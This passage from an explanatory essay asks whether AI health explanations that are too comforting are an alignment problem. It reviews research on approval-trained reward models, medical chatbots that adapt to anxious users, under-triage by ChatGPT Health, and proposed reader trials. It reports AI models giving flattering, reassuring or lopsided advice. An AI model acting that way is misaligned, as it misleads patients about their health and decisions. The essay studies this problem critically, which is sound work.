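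However, when the same team tested one of Anthropic's own preference models (another name for reward models), it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers. That model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Users' raw approval may therefore be a worse training signal than the ones companies use. The test used 360 artificial prompts, so the result may not hold for real conversations.

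Together, these studies make it plausible that training on approval would make explanations too comforting. But most of the demonstrated harm comes from wrong answers. The idea that this training also favors true but lopsided explanations, like A, is an inference from the same mechanism.

### Has anyone shown this for medical results?

A misread explanation is apparently not a failure of AI alignment. In the closest study, *G-CARL*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese technology company Baidu collected 2,450 real online consultations in which patients had uploaded medical reports and asked about them. They then trained models by checking each medical claim against reference works and each answer against a checklist for that patient, which an AI had drafted and clinicians had revised. An answer lost points for ignoring the patient's main concern or for being dismissive.

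The researchers compared this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The original model scored 1.63 for overall quality, the checklist-trained model scored 1.83, and the preference-trained model scored 1.03, so preference training seems to have made the model worse.

Xie and colleagues attribute this result to preference data that covered too few of the possible answers, and they don't report that the preference-trained model was too comforting. The result therefore probably isn't the predicted harm from training on approval, though it looks similar. Another AI model, GPT-5.2, gave the scores. Fifty people without medical training rated how understandable the explanations were, but nobody tested what they believed or would do.

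Other medical studies show that chatbots adapt to the user, but not that approval training is the cause. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* describes how three chatbots advised on 67 cases of unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that doctors sometimes find by chance on a scan. Who was asking and how anxious they sounded affected each chatbot differently, and no way of asking consistently brought the advice closer to that of specialists. Claude, for instance, responded to anxiety about treatment mainly by hedging. The paper links these differences to how each company trains its models, but comparing finished products can't separate the effect of training from that of their other differences.

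### Does this belong to alignment at all?

One view is that "alignment" is a fashionable new name for the old problem of misreading. Health educators and interface designers worked on that problem long before chatbots existed. Most volunteers who read the university's standard prostate report, which no AI had written, failed to see that it described cancer.

Much of the problem is a matter of design. If the man never books his colonoscopy because the button is hard to find, the app needs a better designer. But an AI company also chooses what its training rewards. If training on approval makes explanations more comforting, a better layout won't remove the cause, and each new version of the model may bring the problem back. Reani and Tian also distinguish alignment from usability. Usability concerns ease and efficiency, while alignment in their sense also requires users to be able to see the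 limits of the system's authority, which even a very easy-to-use explanation can fail to show.

*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) takes the opposite approach and counts interfaces that help people understand and verify AI outputs as part of alignment. Whether a misreading counts as an alignment failure matters less than whether the people who train the model learn about it. Calling it one is useful if that gets them to look for misreadings.

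A more political objection is that calling a failure "human-side" blames readers and excuses developers. A company could argue that its answer was accurate and came with a disclaimer, so whatever followed was the patient's responsibility. The phrase "aligning humans to AI" is open to the same objection.

The best reply is that "human-side" describes where the failure appears, not who should fix it. A company can find common misreadings by testing its explanations on readers before patients see them. If 20 of every 100 readers draw the same wrong conclusion, the company can foresee that others will too, and it can change the text much more easily than patients can change how they read. Similarly, a drug company that found patients regularly misreading a correct dosing label should rewrite the label. Still, the objection is a fair criticism of the name, which is easy to misuse.

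AI developers can't excuse misread explanations by pointing out that patients also misread their doctors. Few people would call that an alignment failure, but doctors are already responsible for more than the accuracy of what they say. Sharma and colleagues use the doctor–patient relationship as an example of the same risk, because a doctor influences both the treatments a patient can get and how she understands her own health. Medicine responds to this risk with ethical training and a duty to act in the patient's interest.

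Another difference is scale. A doctor who reassures people too readily misleads her own patients, but a widely used model that does the same could mislead millions. Its developer can also correct the problem for all users at once.

The objection does set a fair standard for whether to use the tool, which is to compare it with what the patient would otherwise have had. If 30 of every 100 people misread the original report and only 10 misread the AI explanation, the AI has helped. But if a differently trained model would have misled only 5, the 5 extra misreadings are still a reason to change the training.

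### Separating a model fault from a reader's error

One kind of model fault is detectable without any readers. An AI can get the facts right and still give them the wrong weight in its advice, as ChatGPT Health did when it identified early signs of respiratory failure and advised waiting. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, found a way to measure this. They asked models how likely a patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. If a missed emergency is c times as bad as an unnecessary visit, a consistent adviser sends the patient to hospital whenever:

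probability of an emergency > 1 / (1 + c)

If a missed emergency is only as bad as a wasted trip, a model should advise seeking care when the chance of an emergency is above 50%. If it is 10 times as bad, that threshold falls to about 9%. When a model puts the chance at 30% and still advises waiting, the advice makes sense only if a missed emergency is less than 2.4 times as bad as a wasted trip, and most patients would probably consider it worse than that.

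The team used the cases from the ChatGPT Health study. The models they highlight were very good at ranking cases by how likely they were to be emergencies, but the priorities implied by their advice varied widely. One of them was GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of the under-triage may therefore have come from the model's priorities rather than its medical knowledge. But the researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and their main analysis rests on the same four emergencies that limited the original study.

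An explanation that passes on facts, coverage and weighting may still mislead people through its wording. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people with the same kind of result to one of two expert-approved explanations. This keeps the readers alike while the explanation changes, much as Liang and colleagues did with their two shopping chatbots. One explanation would come from the model under test, and the other from clinicians and writers who had revised their text until further changes stopped helping. Everyone would see the same screen layout, so that the interface couldn't explain a difference.

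Suppose 20 of every 100 people decide badly after reading the model's explanation, and 8 of every 100 do after reading the other explanation. The model's explanation is then responsible for about 12 of the 20 bad decisions. The remaining 8 may reflect readers' own errors, their circumstances or the limits of any written text. To find out whether approval training caused those 12 bad decisions, the researchers would also have to compare two versions of the same model, one trained on readers' immediate ratings and one on the quality of their later decisions.

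This test assigns responsibility only across a group. If the man with piles cancelled his colonoscopy, the test couldn't show whether he was one of the 12 or one of the 8.
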